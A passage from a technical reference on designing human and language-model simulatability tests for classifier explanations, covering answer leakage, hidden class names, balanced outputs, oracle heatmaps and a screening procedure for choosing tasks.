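The observer is right in six of the ten cases without the explanation and nine with it, a gain of 30 points. The average change is 3/6 = 0.5 in the six leaking cases and (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0 in the four non-leaking cases. The adjusted score is the mean of these two averages, (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, or 25 points.

On balance, this explanation helped only where it gave the answer away. The adjustment still removed only 5 of the 30 points, because the half of the formula that covers leaking cases compares an observer who has the answer with one who doesn't.

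Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem, and point to extreme cases. If every explanation leaks, as the corner patches do, there are no non-leaking cases and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the score can be high. Suppose the patch is missing from one of a hundred pictures, and the observer would get half of the others right without the patch. The leaking group then averages about 0.5. The total is about 0.75 if the observer does better on the remaining picture with the explanation, 0.25 if they do the same, and −0.25 if they do worse.

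Such extremes are realistic. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time for everyday multiple-choice questions and about 97% of the time when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leakage a fault, but they want the score to measure what an explanation adds beyond the answer.

An experiment by Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, suggests that the adjustment doesn't work reliably. They trained a language model to explain whether a sentence matches a picture. When the model received the sentence, the picture and the label, its explanations had an adjusted score of 4.7 points. When it received only the label, the score rose to 6.8. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the difference could be noise, but explanations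 written from the label alone should score much lower than those written with the sentence and picture.

Sia and colleagues propose testing the model on an edited input instead. If an explanation relies on the statement that a dog is an animal, replacing "dog" with "animal" in the sentence should produce a predictable output. By this measure, explanations written from the label alone scored far worse than those written from the full input. The test measures faithfulness and involves no participants, but the same idea works with people. When participants predict the output after an edit, they can already see the original output, so an explanation that reveals it gives them no advantage.

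If a tester does use the adjusted score, it is better to report the two groups separately, with the number of cases in each. In the invented example, "50 points in six leaking cases, 0 in four others" is much more informative than "25 points".

Leaks can affect ratings too. Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a high rating was whether a language model could guess the output from the explanation alone, although these explanations were rated only 0.14 to 0.19 points higher on average. The adjusted score did not correlate well with the ratings.

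### Hiding the class names

Even without a leak, participants can score well by simply naming the true class, and language models have the same shortcut.

*ConSim*, which uses language models as participants, hides the class names to try to block this shortcut. In some conditions, the language model gets an explanation of the whole classifier with the task description, and sometimes also an explanation of each example prediction. The new texts come without explanations because these would leak the label.

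In half of the conditions, "Surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the other names change in the same way. The language model has to use the examples and explanations to work out which texts belong in which class.

The explanations consist of concepts, as in CRAFT, but each concept appears as a short list of words that strongly activate it. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the participant and four collections of texts: biographies, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. It covered 24,560 settings and cost about $7, the price of five participants in Colin and colleagues' study.

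Explanations made no detectable difference when the real class names were shown, but they clearly improved the predictions when the names were hidden. Two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods much as GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers took this as a sign that the rankings were reliable, but acknowledged that they had no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

### How language models get round the explanations

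In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Antonin Poché, who led *ConSim*, re-examined the protocol with a new team. They used six datasets, including news articles and Reddit comments labelled by emotion, with one classifier for each. The participants were four language models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The team tested feature attributions and written rationales as well as concepts. Each run had 20 example texts and 20 test texts, and the classifier was wrong on half of these 40.

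With class names visible, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 had average scores between about 0.64 and 0.68, with or without explanations. Concepts generally added 0.01 to 0.03. LIME, the highest-ranked of the ten attribution methods, significantly improved Qwen's predictions but not Gemma's or Phi-4's. It made Llama's predictions worse. None of the 45 pairwise differences between attribution methods was significant.

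The researchers suspect that the language models mostly classified the texts themselves and ignored the question of what the classifier would do. Several results fit this:

- On one set of film reviews, the models' answers matched the classifier's outputs only 45% to 53% of the time. But when a model knew only the task and the class names, its answers matched the true labels more than 90% of the time.
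- On several other datasets, models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. Always giving the true label would score 0.5, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen a single prediction. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both.
- For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712.
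- Telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's answer even when it disagreed generally lowered its score.

The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the models didn't use them. Explanations helped most where the models could not easily get the answer right without them, for example in telling anger from annoyance.

Hiding the class names removes this shortcut but creates another. The researchers built a baseline in which every "concept" is the name of a class. When the names are visible, the baseline pairs the class "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", and it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. When the names are hidden, it pairs Class_0 with "surgeon", so a language model given the explanation can identify the class and go back to classifying the texts itself.

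This class-naming baseline beat every concept method in the test with hidden names. It scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best concept method, a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activity down into many concepts, few of them active at once). A list of class names was therefore enough to match the sparse autoencoder's entire gain of about 0.116 over no explanation.

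The real methods may have produced their gains in the same way. The concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentists almost as clearly as the word "dentist". Removing the class names from the explanations would not help much, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes. The experiment with hidden names did not include feature attributions, but highlighted words in the examples could also reveal a class.

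The researchers recommend:

- including more of the classifier's mistakes than would normally occur;
- adding a baseline that leaks the label, such as the class-naming one;
- using several language models, preferably capable ones, and reporting the results for each;
- running enough repetitions, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance;
- choosing new or difficult tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows.

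The first of these is not enough on its own, because the study already used as many wrong predictions as right ones. The language models had at most about 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger model might make better use of explanations. It might also be better at guessing hidden class names.

### From simulated participants to real ones

Both shortcuts come from the design of the test, so people can use them too. Human participants know what dentists do, and a person who reads that Class_0 goes with teeth will draw the same conclusion as Qwen. But an experiment without people can't measure how much people rely on these shortcuts.

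Hase and colleagues compared a language model with human observers by having three of the researchers do its task on 600 cases, predicting outputs from the input, the explanation or both. In 78% of cases, the researchers' results matched the language model's on whether the explanation leaked the answer. The results matched much less often on whether the explanation helped. It turned a wrong prediction into a right one in 159 cases for the language model and 105 for the researchers, but only 50 of these were the same cases. Often the researchers could already predict the output correctly without the explanation.

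A language model is therefore a poor substitute for people for finding out which explanation helps them most. It is more useful for checking a test before people take it. For a few dollars, a tester can give a language model the planned test with no explanation, with the real explanations and with a baseline that only names the predicted class. If the language model does as well with the baseline as with the real explanations, it is possible to pass the test without learning anything about the classifier, and the tester should change it before paying anyone to take part. Even if the language model does better with the real explanations, they may not help people.

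## Choosing classes, images and tasks that a trivial explanation cannot pass

A classifier's cue is whatever in the input decides its output, such as the snow behind a husky. An explanation made without the classifier can do well in a test for two reasons. The cue may lie on the most noticeable object in the picture, where an edge detector or salient-object detector will mark it. Or people may be able to guess the output from what they already know, with little help from the explanation. A tester can prevent both by choosing the classes, pictures and task carefully.

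### Balancing right and wrong outputs

Suppose a classifier with two classes is right 90% of the time. A participant who predicts its outputs by always naming the true class will score 90% on ordinary pictures, so even a perfect explanation could add only 10 percentage points. If the tester instead picks 50 pictures that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong, the same participant scores 50%.

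The classifier's two outputs also have to be equally common. If the 50 right answers are all huskies and the 50 mistakes are all wolves that the classifier called huskies, a participant who always predicts "husky" will be right every time. Hase and Bansal's four equal groups prevent this, and their screening test checked that participants understood the balancing.

Balancing requires many pictures when the classifier is accurate. To collect 50 mistakes, a tester needs about 500 pictures if the classifier is right 90% of the time, and about 5,000 if it is right 99% of the time.

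It also doesn't stop people from expecting the classifier to be right. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, measured this expectation with 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given it. One was always the true label. The 41 people who saw no explanations chose the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only 34% of the photographs. The researchers call this belief projection, meaning that people assume an AI will decide as they would.

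Another 46 people also saw saliency maps. The coefficients of the published regression give these accuracies:

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 86% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 83% | 47% |

The maps helped people predict the mistakes. The small drop on right outputs could be chance, but it matters for the total, because the total depends on how many outputs are right:

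| Share of right outputs in the test | No explanation | Saliency map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (as in the experiment) | 50.9% | 59.1% | +8.3 points |
| 50% | 59.5% | 65.0% | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 80.7% | 79.4% | −1.3 points |

The difference is zero when about 82% of the outputs are right. The same maps, read by the same people, would look useful in a balanced test but slightly harmful on a random sample of outputs from a good classifier.

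Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of how people read a map. They propose that people compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. With two possible labels, the theory reduces to

$$\frac{P(\text{true label} \mid \text{map})}{P(\text{other label} \mid \text{map})} = \frac{P(\text{true label})}{P(\text{other label})} \times e^{\lambda (s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{other}})}$$

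The probabilities without a map come from the group that saw no explanations. Each $s$ is the similarity between the map on the screen and the average of the regions that other participants had drawn for that label, and $\lambda$ is a constant fitted to the data. The theory's predictions for single photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Part of this agreement must come from the theory's starting point, which is the answers people gave without maps, but adding the maps significantly improved the predictions.

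If the theory is right, a salient-object map should strengthen people's belief that the classifier was correct, because the map will usually resemble what they would draw for the true label. In a balanced test, the gains on correct outputs and the losses on incorrect ones would then largely cancel out. The experiment did not include such a map, so this remains a prediction.

A tester should also look for classes that people would justify by pointing to different parts of the picture, so that a faithful map has a chance to help. If people would draw the same region for both labels, the two similarities are equal, the exponent is zero and the map has no effect on their judgement. This could be why no map helped with the foxes, whose ears are in the same place in both species.

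### Putting two objects in the picture

If the most noticeable object is also the cue, even a comparison between a trained and an untrained network can mislead. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this happened in the randomisation tests. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a network with random weights may well respond to it, and a trained network does use it. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the attribution method is sensitive to the weights. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and what is in the pictures.

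To separate the two, they built tasks in which the right map can't be the obvious one. For one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, and both were right on 99% of new pictures. Maps from gradient saliency and Guided Backpropagation marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both kinds of map also looked different from those of an untrained network, although Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test.

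The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, so it doesn't show how reliably the methods pass. It also doesn't make Guided Backpropagation a good choice for ordinary photographs, where its maps hardly changed when the weights did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reasonably concludes that a randomisation test assesses a combination of method, network and task.

The digits and shapes would also make a good test with people. Both networks classify the same pictures, so an edge map is identical for both. If participants have to say which network a map is meant to explain, and both networks are equally common, they would average 50% correct with edge maps, no matter how much they know about digits. With faithful maps, they could get close to 100%.

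Yona and Greenfeld did something similar with photographs. They placed a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, next to one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the member of the first group. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on which object the network was trained to name. The network was right only about 77% of the time, so a tester can't assume it always relied on the correct half. To find out for each pair, a tester could replace the baboon with another picture from its group and see whether the output changes.

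### A task without useful prior knowledge

Balancing removes the advantage of naming the true class. Baer and colleagues instead chose a task in which people have no idea what the true class is. They used synthetic time series of 200 points, drawn as curves. Each was a random walk with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added somewhere. The peak or valley was 30 points wide and 1 high or deep.

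The curves have many other bumps. A random walk with steps of about 0.15 typically drifts by 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 over 30 points, almost as much as the real peak or valley. A baseline heatmap that marked the most prominent bump would therefore often mark the wrong one.

The researchers told participants that an AI had classified the curves, but there was no trained classifier. The answer shown was always the true class, so the researchers knew exactly what caused every output. They made each heatmap from the true location of the peak or valley, then added noise and smoothing so that it looked like a real attribution. To make a heatmap less correct, they shifted the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%, keeping the colours and smoothness the same.

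The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test and showed participants where to look, but they still had to see whether the curve went up or down there to answer correctly.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They were split at random into four groups, one for each level of correctness. Each person predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

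| Overlap with the true cause | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when overlap decreased from 100% to 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. It fell by another 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, which was significant, and by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%. Before the experiment, the researchers had defined the smallest drop that would matter as 10 points, or two more errors in 20 curves, and they could rule out a drop of that size between 70% and 55%.

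The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while most of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

Only 12 of the 23 high scorers with correct heatmaps could state the rule, while 9 stated a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have understood more than they wrote, because shapes are hard to put into words. Self-assessments did little to show who had understood, since 37% of the group with the least correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with fully correct ones.

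People shown a fully correct heatmap, which is an oracle explanation here, scored 19 points above chance, so the task leaves room for a good explanation to help. The low scores with poor heatmaps suggest that people can't do the task from general knowledge. But without a group that saw no heatmaps, it is unclear why people shown heatmaps with 55% overlap scored near chance. They may have been unable to do the task from the curves alone, or the shifted heatmap may have drawn their attention away from a peak they would otherwise have noticed.

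### When an oracle explanation doesn't help

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included a group without explanations. Their 42 participants all had some experience with machine learning, and each did two tasks.

In one task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels. The other was trained on pictures in which cars, vans and lorries were labelled as trains and buses, so it detected the wrong vehicles. After studying 32 examples, participants said which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures and answered three questions about which one a company should use.

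In the other task, they saw 12 pictures with a single network's output for each and judged whether blurring a large part of the picture would change the output.

| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
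| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without explanations. The researchers were surprised that the oracle failed, because they had expected it to give an upper limit on what heatmaps could achieve.

With about six people per group, though, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. When the oracle stayed visible during the test, it added 7.8 points in the first task and 11.2 in the second. Even if all answers are independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −5 to +21 and from −5 to +27 points, so the oracle may have had no effect or may have helped as much as Grad-CAM did with the huskies.

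The oracle was also unusual because its maps encoded the networks' outputs, much as the red patches in the corners did. If a network predicted a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle, or some rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If it predicted neither, its map highlighted another object in the first task and random specks in the second. When the two networks agreed, the more confident one's map was brighter. Participants had to work out these rules from 32 examples. A map of the true cause would instead have shown that one of the networks was responding to cars.

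The written answers suggest that participants still learned something from the oracle. Of the 12 people who saw it, 5 described how the networks handled cars and other vehicles, compared with 1 of 6 without explanations and 3 of 24 with real heatmaps. In the blur task, the explanations may have distracted participants. When the network had found no train or bus, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the 6 people without explanations mentioned this pattern, compared with 4 of the 12 with the oracle and 3 of the 24 with real heatmaps.

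Before relying on the oracle, a tester should therefore ask a few people what they think it shows. It also helps to try the oracle in words, such as "This network looks for cars." If the sentence raises people's scores and the heatmap doesn't, people can do the task, but a heatmap may be the wrong way to help them.

### A screening procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own combination of precautions from several of these experiments, none of which tested it as a whole. Discarding unsuitable tasks has a precedent. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* recounts that Wiegreffe and Pinter, when studying whether attention weights explain a language model's decisions, dropped every dataset where the weights had nothing to explain because a model with learned attention did no better than one with equal weights.

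1. **Confirm the cue.** Change only the suspected cue and check that the output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a cue for one class and then added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue only if more than 85% of these outputs switched to the planted class.
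2. **Measure the overlap between the cue and each baseline map.** Let $Q$ be the pixels of the cue and $T$ the strongest fifth of the baseline map's pixels. The share of the cue that the map covers is

$$c = \frac{|T \cap Q|}{|Q|}$$

A random map has an average $c$ of 0.2, whatever the size of the cue. A much higher value suggests that the baseline map reveals the cue.

3. **Balance the outputs** and calculate the scores of simple strategies, such as naming the true class or choosing the more common output.
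4. **Run a pilot** with separate groups for no explanation, at least two model-independent explanations and an oracle explanation.
5. **Keep the task only if the oracle helps and the others don't.** One possible rule is that no model-independent explanation may beat no explanation by more than 2 points, and the oracle must beat every other group by at least 10.
6. **Fix the choice** of classes, pictures and exclusion rules in writing before testing any real attribution method.
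7. **Test the real methods on new participants**, and repeat all the pilot conditions alongside them.
8. **Report the rejected tasks** with their pilot scores.

The first three steps need no participants, so a tester can go through dozens of class pairs before paying anyone. The overlap is only a rough guide, because people may not use a cue even when the baseline map covers it completely.

### Three class pairs, with invented numbers

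Suppose a tester has three classifiers, each with a known cue. Each pilot group has 40 people, and half of each classifier's outputs are wrong. All the numbers are invented.

| | Robins and wrens | Tractors and lorries | Two species of moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Any red patch | Soil or asphalt | Spacing of fine lines on the wings |
| Share of the cue covered by an edge map | 40% | 12% | 70% |
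| Share covered by a bottom-up saliency map | 90% | 9% | 45% |
| Accuracy without explanations | 58% | 61% | 54% |
| Accuracy with edge maps | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy with bottom-up saliency maps | 71% | 58% | 53% |
| Accuracy with the oracle | 76% | 80% | 57% |
| Decision | Reject | Keep | Reject |

The robin pair fails as a test because a bottom-up saliency map marks red patches without using the classifier. The map raises accuracy by 13 points, and the oracle adds only 5 more. A real attribution method that scored 72% here would look impressive compared with no explanation, but software that never ran the classifier could match it. The tester might fix this by choosing pictures that also contain something equally colourful that the classifier ignores, such as a bright blue flower, because the saliency map would then mark both.

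With the moths, even the oracle adds only 3 points. It marks the wings, but people can't tell which property of the wings matters. If a written oracle ("It measures how far apart the lines are") raised people's accuracy to 85%, the pair would be suitable for testing explanations that describe which property the classifier uses, but not for comparing heatmaps.

The tractors pass. As with the huskies, people and baseline maps favour the main object, while the oracle map marks the ground and adds 19 points.

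The three pilots, with 480 people in total, would cost $672 before fees at the $1.40 per person that Colin and colleagues paid. The main experiment could then compare real methods on the tractors. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the experiment needs about 90 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 5 points.

### Choosing tasks by noisy pilots

A pilot with 40 people per group is too small for such fine distinctions. With the same standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups is 12 × √(2/40) = 2.7 points. If a model-independent map truly adds 5 points in every task, about 13% of pilots will still measure a gain of 2 points or less by chance. A tester who tries ten such tasks has roughly a 76% chance of finding at least one where the map seems to give that little help.

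This is why the main experiment needs new participants and repeated controls. Luck in the pilot can't carry over to new people, so if the map really adds 5 points, the second measurement will tend to show it. The tester may then have to admit that the task was a poor choice, but won't publish an inflated advantage for the real methods. The final estimate should not include the chosen task's pilot scores, because the tester chose the task for those scores.

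Repeating the study with new pictures from the same classes, balanced in the same way, protects against a result that depends on a few odd pictures. If only the participants are new, the baseline map would fail on those pictures again.

Readers can also use the list of rejected tasks to judge how selective the tester was. A method that works on a task chosen from three candidates is more promising than one that works on a task chosen from fifty.

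### A bias towards background cues

The procedure tends to reject classifiers that rely on the main object and keep those that rely on the background. A good result therefore shows that a method can reveal an unexpected cue, not that it helps in general. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a method adds 20 points when the cue is in the background and nothing otherwise. If one in ten real classifiers relies on the background, the method's average gain is 2 points.

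This objection is correct, and the best reply is to limit the claim. A developer who suspects that something is wrong with a classifier cares about these cases. But a company that wants to put heatmaps next to every output needs to know the average gain, so it should test on a random sample of its own images, with a model-independent explanation as a control.

The bias can also distort the ranking of methods. If all the tasks that pass have large cues, such as soil or snow, the tester will conclude that coarse maps are best.

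Baseline maps can fail to reveal a cue in the background, on one of two equally noticeable objects (as with the digits and shapes), or on one part of an object (as with the legs of the animals in Two4Two). A tester can look for tasks of each kind, with both small and large cues, and report the results separately.

### Cues that nobody knows about

The most serious objection is that the procedure tests people under unrealistically good conditions. The tester knows the cue and picks pictures that contain it, but a developer with a faulty classifier usually doesn't know what to look for.

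Adebayo and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They showed 200 people a dog-breed classifier that was either sound or relied on a planted cue, and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been told about possible planted cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, the training pictures that most influenced the output, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names. The table gives the median answers.

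| Explanation | Not told, sound | Not told, faulty | Told, sound | Told, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only when people had been told about the cue. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown. That slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad, since people who saw its maps were less willing to recommend the faulty classifier than the sound one, whether or not they had been told. Even so, a median rating of 3 is not enough to keep a faulty classifier out of use.

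The researchers also found false alarms, where attribution maps marked a cue that the network ignored. They used the similarity index SSIM to compare each attribution map with one that marked only the planted cue. When the cue was a text tag on the dog pictures, gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. SSIM has known weaknesses, but the tag's sharp edges probably explain the high score for networks that ignored it. An edge detector would mark those edges too, so a conspicuous tag is a poor cue for a test and would probably fail at the second step of the screening.

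A cue can also be too inconspicuous. When the planted cue was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods revealed it reliably. The most useful cues for a test, such as snow and soil, don't attract attention by themselves but are easy to recognise once a map highlights them.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps do contain information about unknown cues, even if people can't see it. They trained 200 networks on simple pictures of geometric shapes, 100 that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained another network to tell from an Integrated Gradients heatmap which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the remaining 30 of each for testing.

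On flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue. On three-dimensional scenes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. A heatmap that ignored the model would have scored 50%, because it would look the same for both kinds of network.

This reply doesn't show that heatmaps are useful to people. The researchers saw no obvious signal in the heatmaps of pictures without the cue, and they did not test whether participants could find one. The cue was also less unknown than the paper's title suggests, because the network that read the heatmaps had been trained on 70 faulty examples with the same cue. Few developers have comparable examples to train on.

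A screened task is best seen as an easy first test, and success on it only justifies a harder one. If a heatmap doesn't help people find a recognisable cue in pictures that all contain it, there is little reason to expect it to help with an unknown cue that appears in one picture out of a thousand.

The tester can also restore some of the missing realism in the main experiment by not telling participants that there is a cue to find, showing them pictures that don't contain it, and reweighting the scores to reflect the usual share of correct outputs, as in the calculation from the data of Yang and colleagues. The tester can also count false alarms separately and include equal numbers of sound and faulty classifiers, so that participants who always report a fault score 50%.
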